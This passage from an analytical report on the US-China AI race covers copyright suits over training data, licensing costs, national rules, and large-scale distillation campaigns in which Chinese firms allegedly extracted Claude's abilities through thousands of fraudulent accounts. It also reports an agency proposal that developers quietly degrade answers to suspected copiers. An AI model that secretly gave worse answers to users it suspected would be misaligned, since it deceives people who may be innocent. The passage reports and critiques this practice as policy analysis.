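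Ross had also raised national security in the case. Lidgett (2026) reports in *ROSS Says Anthropic Case Supports 3rd Circ. IP Appeal* that in March Ross pointed the court to arguments linking AI training with security. In June its lawyer told the judges that the ruling against it "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution", according to a transcript from the Third Circuit (2026). Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that in September Ross also cited the Justice Department's statement to the court. These arguments failed. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

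The ruling may not decide much about chatbots, because Ross's tool generated no text of its own and was meant to replace the product Ross had copied from. Commentators disagree about how far the reasoning extends. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, treats the ruling as a warning to generative AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the decision as a disservice to fair use, so writers' groups don't all want stricter rules. Ross has said it will go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court* (2026).

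The next important decision may come from a case about song lyrics. Music publishers want a judge to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training on them and in Claude's answers (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). The judge seemed open to Anthropic's defense at one October hearing (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*), but at a later one she called its fair use arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In November a judge dismissed a separate set of claims over more than 20,000 songs, but the publishers may revise and refile them (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). The *New York Times* case is also awaiting a decision on fair use. American law was still unsettled on November 5, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on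 AI Training* (2026).

### What paying for data would cost

The Anthropic settlement covers about 500,000 books, so it works out at $3,000 a book. A court could have ordered far more or far less. Hwang and Levine give the legal range as $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was intentional. For 500,000 books the total would be:

| Damages per book | Total |
|---|---|
| $750 (legal minimum) | $375 million |
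| $3,000 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $15 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum for intentional copying) | $75 billion |

With a range that wide, it isn't absurd for companies to call the lawsuits a threat to their survival. But $75 billion would be a punishment for past copying, not the price of permission, and Congress could cap the damages while still requiring companies to pay for the work they train on.

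The settlement is small compared with what the companies spend on computing. Suppose American companies put $200 billion a year into data centers, and five of them each paid $1.5 billion a year for data. The five would pay $7.5 billion in total, or slightly under 4% of the data center spending. The companies would notice an expense of that size, but it's hard to see how it would end the country's lead, which rests largely on chips and money.

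Books are only a small part of the data. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), Anthropic stated in a September 2026 court filing that building a general-purpose model required it to collect essentially all the text publicly available on the web. A billion web pages would cost $3 trillion at $3,000 each, which nobody could pay, but only $10 million at one cent each, which a large developer could easily afford. Whether licensing is affordable therefore depends mostly on how ordinary web pages are priced.

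Anthropic also told the court that it had collected the lyrics only as a byproduct. If so, Claude would presumably be about as good without any particular song. Companies need the material as a whole, but each piece is worth so little that finding its owner and negotiating a license can easily cost more than the license itself. This is the companies' best practical argument, and Shimel, who publishes technology news and opposes letting companies train for free, accepts that it could be impossible to license everything individually.

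Collective licensing is the usual answer to this problem. One organization sells permission to use a huge number of works and divides the money among the owners, as already happens with music on the radio. Hwang and Levine doubt that this would work for AI. It would require a central authority, a price that very different creators accept, and a way to measure what each work contributed to the model. The Justice Department fears that only the largest companies could afford the fees. The EFF, a digital rights group that defends fair use, also worries that copyright rulings could leave a few companies in control of AI. A fee based on a developer's revenue would reduce that danger but wouldn't settle how to divide the money.

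A market for training data already exists. OpenAI has agreements with News Corp, the *Financial Times*, the Associated Press and other publishers. Warner Music settled its lawsuits against the AI music companies Suno and Udio and planned joint products with them, according to PYMNTS. The Justice Department notes that publishers can sell access to current or paywalled material whether or not training is fair use.

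Such deals are likely to matter more over time. Hwang and Levine cite a projection by Epoch AI that developers will have used all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. After that, a developer could get ahead only with data that isn't on the open web, and a copyright exemption doesn't give anyone access to a private archive.

The lawsuits haven't visibly slowed American companies so far. Cases against AI developers grew from 38 in January 2025 to apparently 128 in July 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026), and American models stayed ahead of Chinese ones throughout. This is weak evidence that enforcement is harmless, because the companies have paid for only a little of what they used. A court order to destroy and retrain a leading model would do real damage, but a law could forbid that remedy and still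 require payment.

### What China requires of its developers

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers, at least on paper, to train on data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. As Hwang and Levine explain, the rules don't cover models that aren't offered to the Chinese public, including those for research and industry.

Enforcement of the Chinese rules seems weak. DeepSeek reported in one of its papers that it had trained a model on text from Anna's Archive, an online library that includes pirated books. Hwang and Levine think this would technically break the rules, but they mention no penalty. DeepSeek's chatbot, meanwhile, refused to discuss Tiananmen Square. Hwang and Levine conclude that the Communist Party cares more about what models output than about whose books developers copied. This is plausible, although their evidence comes from a single company.

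Chinese courts have ruled against AI services, but for small sums. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that an AI service had infringed copyright by producing pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and awarded 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400. The court refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company hadn't trained the model it used. A court in Hangzhou later held a platform responsible for helping its users make Ultraman pictures. Both cases were mainly about the models' output, so they don't settle whether training on copyrighted works is legal in China.

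American and Chinese developers have therefore behaved more alike than the argument suggests, since Anthropic also faced claims over pirate libraries. Unlike the Chinese developers, though, Anthropic had to pay $1.5 billion. Chinese developers that sell abroad face some of the same legal risk. For example, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the Chinese company MiniMax in California in September 2025. But an American court can do little about a Chinese open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

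China also requires its developers to filter out training material that conflicts with "core socialist values", and the Foundation for American Innovation counts the freedom to train on the whole open internet as an American advantage. But China's government is collecting public data, training people to label it and setting up exchanges where companies can get it. Hwang and Levine complain that American agencies publish their data inconsistently and keep most of it on paper in boxes. The United States could fix that without weakening authors' copyright.

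Even if Chinese developers used all copyrighted work freely, strict American rules wouldn't give them more of it. Two countries can train on the same book, so data isn't scarce in the way land is. Strict rules would raise American costs, and the case for a copyright exemption depends on whether those costs are large enough to change who leads.

### Whether countries are bidding each other down

A government that fears losing AI companies might loosen its copyright law to attract them, its neighbors might then do the same, and creators everywhere would end up with less protection. The current rules vary a good deal:

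| Place | Can a company train a commercial model without permission? |
|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, since a 2018 reform, unless it unreasonably harms the owner's interests |
| Singapore | Yes, since 2021, if it has lawful access to the work |
| European Union | Yes, since a 2019 directive, unless the owner has opted out |
| United Kingdom | No specific exception, because the existing one covers only non-commercial research |
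| India | No specific exception, but a government committee has proposed compulsory licenses with royalties |
| United States | Undecided |
| China | Developers must respect intellectual property, but what this means for training is unclear |

Japan, the EU and Singapore adopted their rules before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They wanted to help their technology industries, but they can't have been reacting to the current contest over chatbots.

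Governments have moved in both directions since then. In December 2024 the British government proposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out, partly to make Britain more attractive to AI developers. It backed away after protests from musicians and writers. Australia's government ruled out a copyright exemption for AI training in October 2025. The Indian committee's December 2025 proposal would let developers use any work they can lawfully get. Owners couldn't refuse, but developers would have to pay. The United States is the clearest case of a government loosening its position to compete. Its executive branch wants developers to be able to train without paying, but Congress hasn't voted for it.

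Countries do face pressure to loosen copyright, because each country's law applies only within its borders and training can take place anywhere. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training after failing to show that any of the training took place in the United Kingdom. A company can train in a permissive country and sell the result in a strict one. Hwang and Levine's warning about developers leaving is realistic in that sense, though they name no leading developer that has left.

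A strict country can respond by regulating what companies sell there. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting European copyright opt-outs, and it intends the rule to cover models trained elsewhere. The EU can probably insist on this because its market is so large. Smaller countries would have more trouble, since developers could choose not to sell there.

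### Taking the data before the law settles

Uncertain copyright law gives developers a reason to copy material before licensing it. Suppose licenses would cost a developer $1 billion and take two years to arrange. If it copies the material today instead, there is a 50% chance that a court later makes it pay $1.5 billion. Copying costs $750 million on average and involves no delay, so the developer copies, even though the penalty is larger than the license fee. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion plus twice the value of the two years. A company that believes a few months' lead could be decisive would value two years so highly that hardly any realistic penalty would deter it.

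Once a developer has built a successful product from copied data, the copying is harder to undo. The developer has money for lawyers and settlements, and millions of people use the product, which gives judges a public benefit to weigh against the harm to authors. The Justice Department relies on this benefit in its statement, arguing that AI models are "rapidly reshaping the economy and national security", which nobody could have argued about a chatbot in 2015.

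Something similar happened with American land. Many settlers occupied public land illegally, and this worked often enough that in 1841 Congress passed a general law letting such squatters buy the land they lived on, ahead of other buyers.

Latecomers may also find less text free to collect, because website owners have more ways to keep AI companies out than they used to. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, now lets them block AI companies' crawlers or charge for access. The earliest developers collected much of the web before these tools existed. A new company that wants the same text may have to pay for some of it or do without.

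The copying is well documented. Anthropic's settlement covered books it allegedly took from pirate libraries and kept, though the company admitted no wrongdoing. DeepSeek named its pirate source in print. Brinsa recounts that people at Ross tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login even though they had heard this broke the rules, and that one employee used a student account and hid that he worked for a competitor.

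The motive is much less certain. No evidence made public in these cases shows a company planning to grow too important for a court to stop. More may come out about OpenAI. In November 2025 a judge ordered its lawyers to hand over internal messages about the company's deleted training datasets, as Law360 reported. In March 2026 she ordered it to produce parts of its president's journal, along with 88 million records of its models' output from before it added a filter against reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) gives no details of the journal's contents.

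Developers who copied first may simply have believed it was legal. Google built a book search engine by scanning millions of books without permission, and an appeals court later ruled this legal. Image search had a similar history. Hwang and Levine credit such rulings with much of America's success on the internet, and they have a point, because a search engine that needed permission from every website might never have started. But a developer can expect to win in court and also know that being established will help if it loses.

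Being first doesn't always work, either. Ross closed in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, five years before it lost the appeal. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and carry on, and the settlement didn't require it to withdraw any model. Ross also had a weaker legal case because it had copied from a direct competitor, so these two examples aren't enough to show that size made the difference. It would be worrying if a doubtful claim survived mainly because the company had enough money to defend it.

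The waste here differs from the rent dissipation of a land rush because the text is still there after a developer copies it, and most of the loss falls on the people who wrote it. Shimel pays reporters and editors, has never received anything from an AI company for training, and can't find out which of his articles the companies used. He cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and 15% when none did. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits. If readers stop visiting, publishers will have less money to produce the reporting that future models would learn from.

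The companies reply that copyright has never covered facts, ideas or style, so training a model to learn these from an article takes nothing the publisher owned. Alsup largely agreed. Shimel's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because an owner can't enforce even an undisputed right against a company that hides what it copied. Two bills in Congress would help with this. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners demand records of the works a developer used, and the CLEAR Act would make developers file notices about their training data. Congress hasn't passed either bill, and neither would require developers to pay for the works they train on.

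Shimel also asks why authors should bear the cost if AI really is a national project. Copyright owners can already claim compensation from the United States when the government, or a contractor acting on its behalf, infringes their copyright. The Justice Department said explicitly that it wasn't claiming OpenAI had acted for the government. If national security does require free training data, the government could pay the authors with public money and leave the companies' costs unchanged. American developers would then be no worse placed against Chinese ones, which is all the national security argument requires.

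## Copying a rival's model, and what it does to the lead

The American companies that want free use of other people's writing are much stricter about competitors who train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government accused eight Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. If the accusations are true, the leader in AI pays for advances that its rivals then get for less money. Copying that shortens the lead gives the leader less room for caution. But copying could also make losing less frightening, which would make caution easier.

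### Why distillation is cheap

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking one. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, a student model learns to match all of its teacher's probabilities. Outsiders can't do this to a model like Claude because they see only the finished text. People now use "distillation" more loosely to mean training on a stronger model's answers, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

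Suppose a developer wants its model to program better. It sends the teacher 100,000 programming problems, throws away the solutions that don't work, and trains the student on the rest. The teacher's developer had to work out how to train a model to solve such problems, and most of what it tried probably failed. The copying developer pays for the answers and one training run. The saving is large because AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

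Distillation copies some abilities better than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a much smaller model, the smaller model scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. Epoch AI calls the overall evidence "patchy" but thinks a company that distills could come close to the frontier with several times less compute. That would not cancel the American advantage. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the accused companies, combined. If distillation tripled what Chinese companies could do with each chip, a tenfold disadvantage would still be more than threefold.

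The best models also need reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Those attempts have to be the model's own, and producing them takes most of the compute. Lambert adds that training on a particular teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse, and researchers have to work out why case by case. But a student can also surpass its teacher, and Lambert thinks a mid-sized Claude model once did so after Anthropic distilled it from a larger one.

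### What the law protects

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself and can run it the same day, whereas distillation produces a new and usually weaker model. Breaking into a company's computers to get the weights is a crime. Trade secret law also covers methods, data and designs that a company keeps confidential. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems while he worked with Chinese companies.

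The 2026 accusations are about models' answers, which the law protects much less. Copyright helps little, because American law requires a human author. Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, which means taking apart an honestly obtained product to learn how it works. It forbids lying to get a secret, but a company would have to show that the copier got a secret and not just text the company sells to any customer. The best candidate for such a secret is probably the reasoning a model produces before it answers, which developers now mostly hide.

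American developers' terms of service forbid customers to use a model's answers to build competing models, and TechInformed points out that the developers' remedies depend on enforcing those terms. Enforcing them is difficult against a company in China with few American assets. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) therefore wants the US government to treat distillation as an ordinary technique and to punish the fraud that some companies use to get access. This distinction is useful because fraud is wrong whatever the buyer does with the answers.

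### The accusations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' hidden reasoning around the time DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security.

The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer. The three companies were mainly after Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

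American competitors then began to cooperate. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through an industry nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios promised them government intelligence as well.

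In a June letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had seen until then to extract Claude's capabilities (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5.

In a joint advisory on September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI) of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The US agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. They called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data it got by distillation.

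Part of this advisory can't be right as written. The agencies list Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released V3 and R1 before any of those three came out, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot also includes an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone may download and use.

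Two days later, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company named seven Chinese developers. StepFun wasn't among them, but Xiaomi and SenseTime were. Anthropic's figures for 2026 are:

| Company | February disclosure | June letter | September disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million, May to July |
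| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | No figure |
| Zhipu | – | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | – | – | No figure |

The periods differ in length, and Alibaba's two overlap, so the columns don't add up to a meaningful total.

### China's response

China's commerce ministry dismissed the American advisory the next day, shortly before planned talks between the two governments, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The ministry also accused the United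 States of a double standard and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Beijing had called the threat of sanctions "technological bullying" in July, according to DW.

Chinese officials also accuse American companies of distilling Chinese models, as Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports. At least one American developer, Thinking Machines, used data generated by a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in training its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines had a legal way to do this.

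Calling distillation neutral doesn't answer the charge of fraud, which is the stronger part of the American complaint. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, responded more pointedly to the accusation against Alibaba, calling it an attempt to "kick away the ladder" after climbing it (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Three months later, Anthropic also named SenseTime.

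### How much of China's progress depends on copying

The three American agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. Scale is poor evidence for that. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection against copying, cautions that the counts are the provider's allegations and have not been independently verified.

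Even if the counts are accurate, they include much more than training examples. Anthropic found that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's own customers to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its internal systems. The counts can also understate the copying, because they leave out other American models and any transcripts developers bought from resellers.

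In February Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. By comparison, one of the main training sets for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Lambert thought the two companies' data could noticeably improve a model but doubted it was crucial, and he considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. His judgment of DeepSeek is now out of date, since Anthropic's September count is about 80 times higher and covers only two weeks.

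Several others doubt that copying explains most of China's progress. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes training on a frontier model's answers as a very good starting point for reasoning, but far from the main cause of that progress. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of Kimi's success came from the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it.

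Anthropic disagrees. It says Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Those experiments are the most direct evidence for a large effect, but they come from a company that also cites distillation as a reason for tighter chip controls. According to TechInformed, Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, suggested that Anthropic may have timed its February announcement to strengthen that argument.

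Test scores can't settle the question because they measure how good a model is, not where its abilities came from. On SCSP's chart, the American lead on Epoch AI's index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. If the agencies are right about the dates, Chinese companies were copying the whole time the lead was tripling. Copying alone evidently doesn't close the gap, though the gap might have grown more without it. This evidence best fits Fedasiuk's conclusion that stopping the campaigns would slow Chinese progress without ending it.

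### How copying affects caution

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is s = min(1, Δ/e), where Δ is its lead and e is enmity. Copying a rival's model can change both Δ and e.

| Situation | Lead Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Copying shortens the lead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Copying also halves enmity | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
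| Copying also cuts enmity to a fifth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

If copying only shortens the lead, the leader goes from fairly careful to reckless, because a rival could now overtake it by skipping a few precautions. But a follower that can copy the winner's model still gets much of the medicine, software and economic growth a little later, so it has less reason to take risks to win. Copying makes the leader more careful overall if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. In this example the lead falls to a quarter, so enmity has to fall below 0.125.

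In this model, only the follower's enmity affects how careful the leader is. If the US is ahead, Chinese fear of being shut out makes it less careful, but American anger about copying doesn't. Chen and Li quote Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins. That expresses an enmity of about 1, which would affect safety only if China were ahead.

Nobody has measured either effect, so the evidence on which is larger is indirect. Distillation probably does shorten the lead somewhat. There is little sign that it has made Chinese developers or officials more relaxed about an American victory. It would reassure them only if they expected to be able to keep copying, and American companies and officials are trying to stop them. The DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu keeps racing partly because he doesn't trust American companies to share their best AI. For now,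 copying seems more likely to reduce caution than to increase it, but this conclusion is weak because it rests mostly on public statements.

The formula also leaves out the fact that a copier can learn only from models it can reach. If a leader kept its best systems to itself near the end of a race, its lead would be longer than published models suggest, and its rivals would know they couldn't count on a share.

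The formula also leaves out harm from the loser's model, because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Anthropic warns that a distilled model doesn't inherit the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or hacking. It also found that distilling general reasoning can transfer dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If the copier then publishes the weights, nobody can take them back. Copying could therefore be dangerous even if it made the leader perfectly careful.

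Safeguards can also make a model harder to copy. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of its Fable model, but the safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu gave up and turned to other models. A developer that fears copying therefore has a commercial reason to build strong safeguards, at least for the skills it most wants to keep to itself.

### Whether anyone will pay to be first

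Economists expect companies to invest less in inventions with low appropriability, because imitators take most of the value.

Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to develop and earns a profit of $250 million a month until a rival matches it and competition drives the profit to zero. If the rival needs six months, the developer earns $1.5 billion, which is $500 million more than it spent. If distillation cuts this to three months, the developer earns $750 million, which is $250 million less than it spent, so it would have done better not to build the model.

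Copying can give a developer less reason to rush out any one model. If the rival can begin copying only after the release, an earlier release brings the same three months of profit sooner. If the rival is instead working independently and will finish on a fixed date, releasing the model a month earlier earns the developer another $250 million. But copying also gives the developer more reason to have its next model ready three months after the release, because the old one will have stopped earning a profit by then.

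Companies can also respond with secrecy. A patent requires an inventor to publish the invention in return for a temporary monopoly, but many companies prefer to protect their lead by keeping the invention secret. Wesley Cohen and colleagues surveyed American manufacturers' research laboratories in the 1990s and found that most relied more on secrecy and on being early to market than on patents. AI developers are becoming more secretive too. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, which outside researchers had been using in their own work.

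Copying hasn't visibly discouraged investment so far. American companies have kept spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers while, according to the agencies, Chinese companies were distilling their models. One explanation is that a data center earns money by serving customers, and a rival can't copy it by querying a model. Another is that investors expect much larger returns later, in which case copying would do more to speed up the contest than to reduce investment in it.

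### What it would cost to stop

Bessent threatened in July to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". Sanctions could cut a company off from American customers and banks, and unlike a contract claim, they don't need a Chinese court's cooperation. But they can't recall weights already published, and many American companies depend on those weights. By February 2026, 69% of new adaptations of open models started from Alibaba's Qwen, according to figures that Sequoia Capital cites. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American startups have asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese models. Sanctions aimed only at fraud, as Fedasiuk proposes, would do less damage than a ban on the models. He considers a ban on distillation itself unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

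Closer checks on customers would take some privacy and convenience from people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as the resale of Claude or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. It is also hard to know whom to suspect, since a company testing a product may send thousands of similar requests. Erik Cambria, an AI professor in Singapore, told CNBC that the boundary between legitimate and abusive use is "often blurry", according to TechInformed.

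The agencies' advice that developers slightly alter answers when they suspect distillation is more troubling. The changes would make copied data less useful without revealing that the developer had noticed the copying. But if the developer is wrong, an engineer or a medical researcher gets worse answers without knowing it.

Holding back the strongest models protects them best. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But a company that holds back a model gives up sales, and everyone else goes without the model. Lambert thinks no leading developer will risk giving up its API business. Restricted releases also conflict with the American aim of having the world use American AI. Fudan University analysts note that Kratsios, in his April memo on distillation, also promises to keep frontier AI broadly accessible worldwide, though they read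 this as access on terms that suit the United States.

In the race model, restricted releases lengthen the lead and probably raise enmity. If they restored a lead of 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would be 0.5. That is better than the 0.2 when copying shortens the lead and enmity stays at 0.5, but worse than the 0.8 with no copying and the same enmity of 0.5. A developer could do better by protecting its model while credibly promising rivals a share of the benefits.

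Lambert would concentrate on chips, since physical goods are much easier to stop at a border than text. Anthropic also supports chip controls, partly because distilling on this scale takes advanced chips. Chip controls would limit how much a copier could do with what it learned, though they wouldn't prevent copying.

### The charge of double standards

Anthropic trained Claude partly on books and web pages without asking their authors, then complained in February that others had trained models on Claude's answers. Fortune (2026) discussed those accusations alongside the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The US government can be accused of the same inconsistency, since it opposes making developers pay for training data while warning that copying from American models threatens the country's lead.

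Anthropic replies that it doesn't object to distillation itself, which it uses to make smaller versions of its own models. It defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to replicate a model's abilities without authorization, typically using fraud. Distilling a rival's model also has a different purpose from training on a novel, because the distilled model competes directly with the original, while a chatbot doesn't usually replace the novels it was trained on. The court in the Ross Intelligence case held a similar purpose against the company, which had copied a competitor's work to build a replacement for it.

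The argument about fraud is convincing, but it doesn't fully excuse American companies, since downloading books from pirate libraries, as Anthropic allegedly did, is also a dishonest way to get training data. The argument about competition is weaker, because authors and news publishers also say that chatbots take their readers.

A consistent rule would let developers learn from anything they obtain honestly and punish them for stealing or lying to get it. It would prohibit using fraudulent accounts or pirate libraries, but allow Thinking Machines to use Kimi. It would not settle what happens when an owner refuses permission. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers, and many websites' terms forbid AI companies to collect their text. AI companies can argue that a customer accepts terms when opening an account, while someone who reads a public web page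 usually agrees to nothing. This legal difference is real but unlikely to satisfy a writer who never had the chance to ask for an agreement.

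## Whether the race story weakens rules and hurries releases

Critics of the race story think that when politicians cite China to argue against safety rules, the rules get weaker or never pass, and developers then release AI systems before testing them properly. Politicians clearly do cite China in this way. But several American states have passed safety laws anyway, and the pressure to release early seems to come mostly from competition among American companies.

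### The China argument against regulation

In January 2025, Trump rescinded an executive order that had made AI companies report basic safety information to the government. The White House called the requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Trump then ordered the AI Action Plan, which told officials to cut "red tape" and to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk. Removing those references would not obviously help the US compete with China, so the race was probably not the only motive.

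In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples of supporters citing competition with China. The head of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand". When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI that month, his advice on China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

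OpenAI and Google had already asked the White House for relief from state rules. OpenAI argued that these rules could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. A company that operates in fifty states would want a single set of rules even if China had no AI industry, so the two companies may have used China as a convenient argument.

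Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later proposal, a June bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and, as a concession to the states' supporters, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. In late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, and the White House was trying to stop the state laws by other means, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains.

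Abiri sees a similar pattern in China. A draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI would have required companies to get a license before offering any service and to make sure the output was true. The final version dropped both requirements, but it kept security assessments and the duty to follow "core socialist values". China's government makes such decisions in private, so Abiri can only infer that competition with the United States was a reason. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to prepare for AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges", so Chinese leaders haven't simply dismissed safety.

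### The states that passed laws anyway

Three large states now have safety laws for the biggest AI developers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
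| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Illinois enacted the most recent of these laws in July 2026, and it is the first in the country to require yearly independent audits. If the race argument weakened rules as much as critics fear, the newer laws should be weaker than the older ones.

Still, the argument may have limited what legislators attempted. The three laws mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing, but let them decide whether to release a model. The record doesn't show whether legislators would have gone further if nobody had mentioned China, or would have stopped at the same point because of industry lobbying or because nobody yet knows what a good technical standard would be.

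The race story has had its clearest effect in the federal government, because Trump could rescind Biden's executive order on AI without Congress. Supporters of deregulation have mostly lost when they needed votes.

### Whether weaker rules would secure a lead

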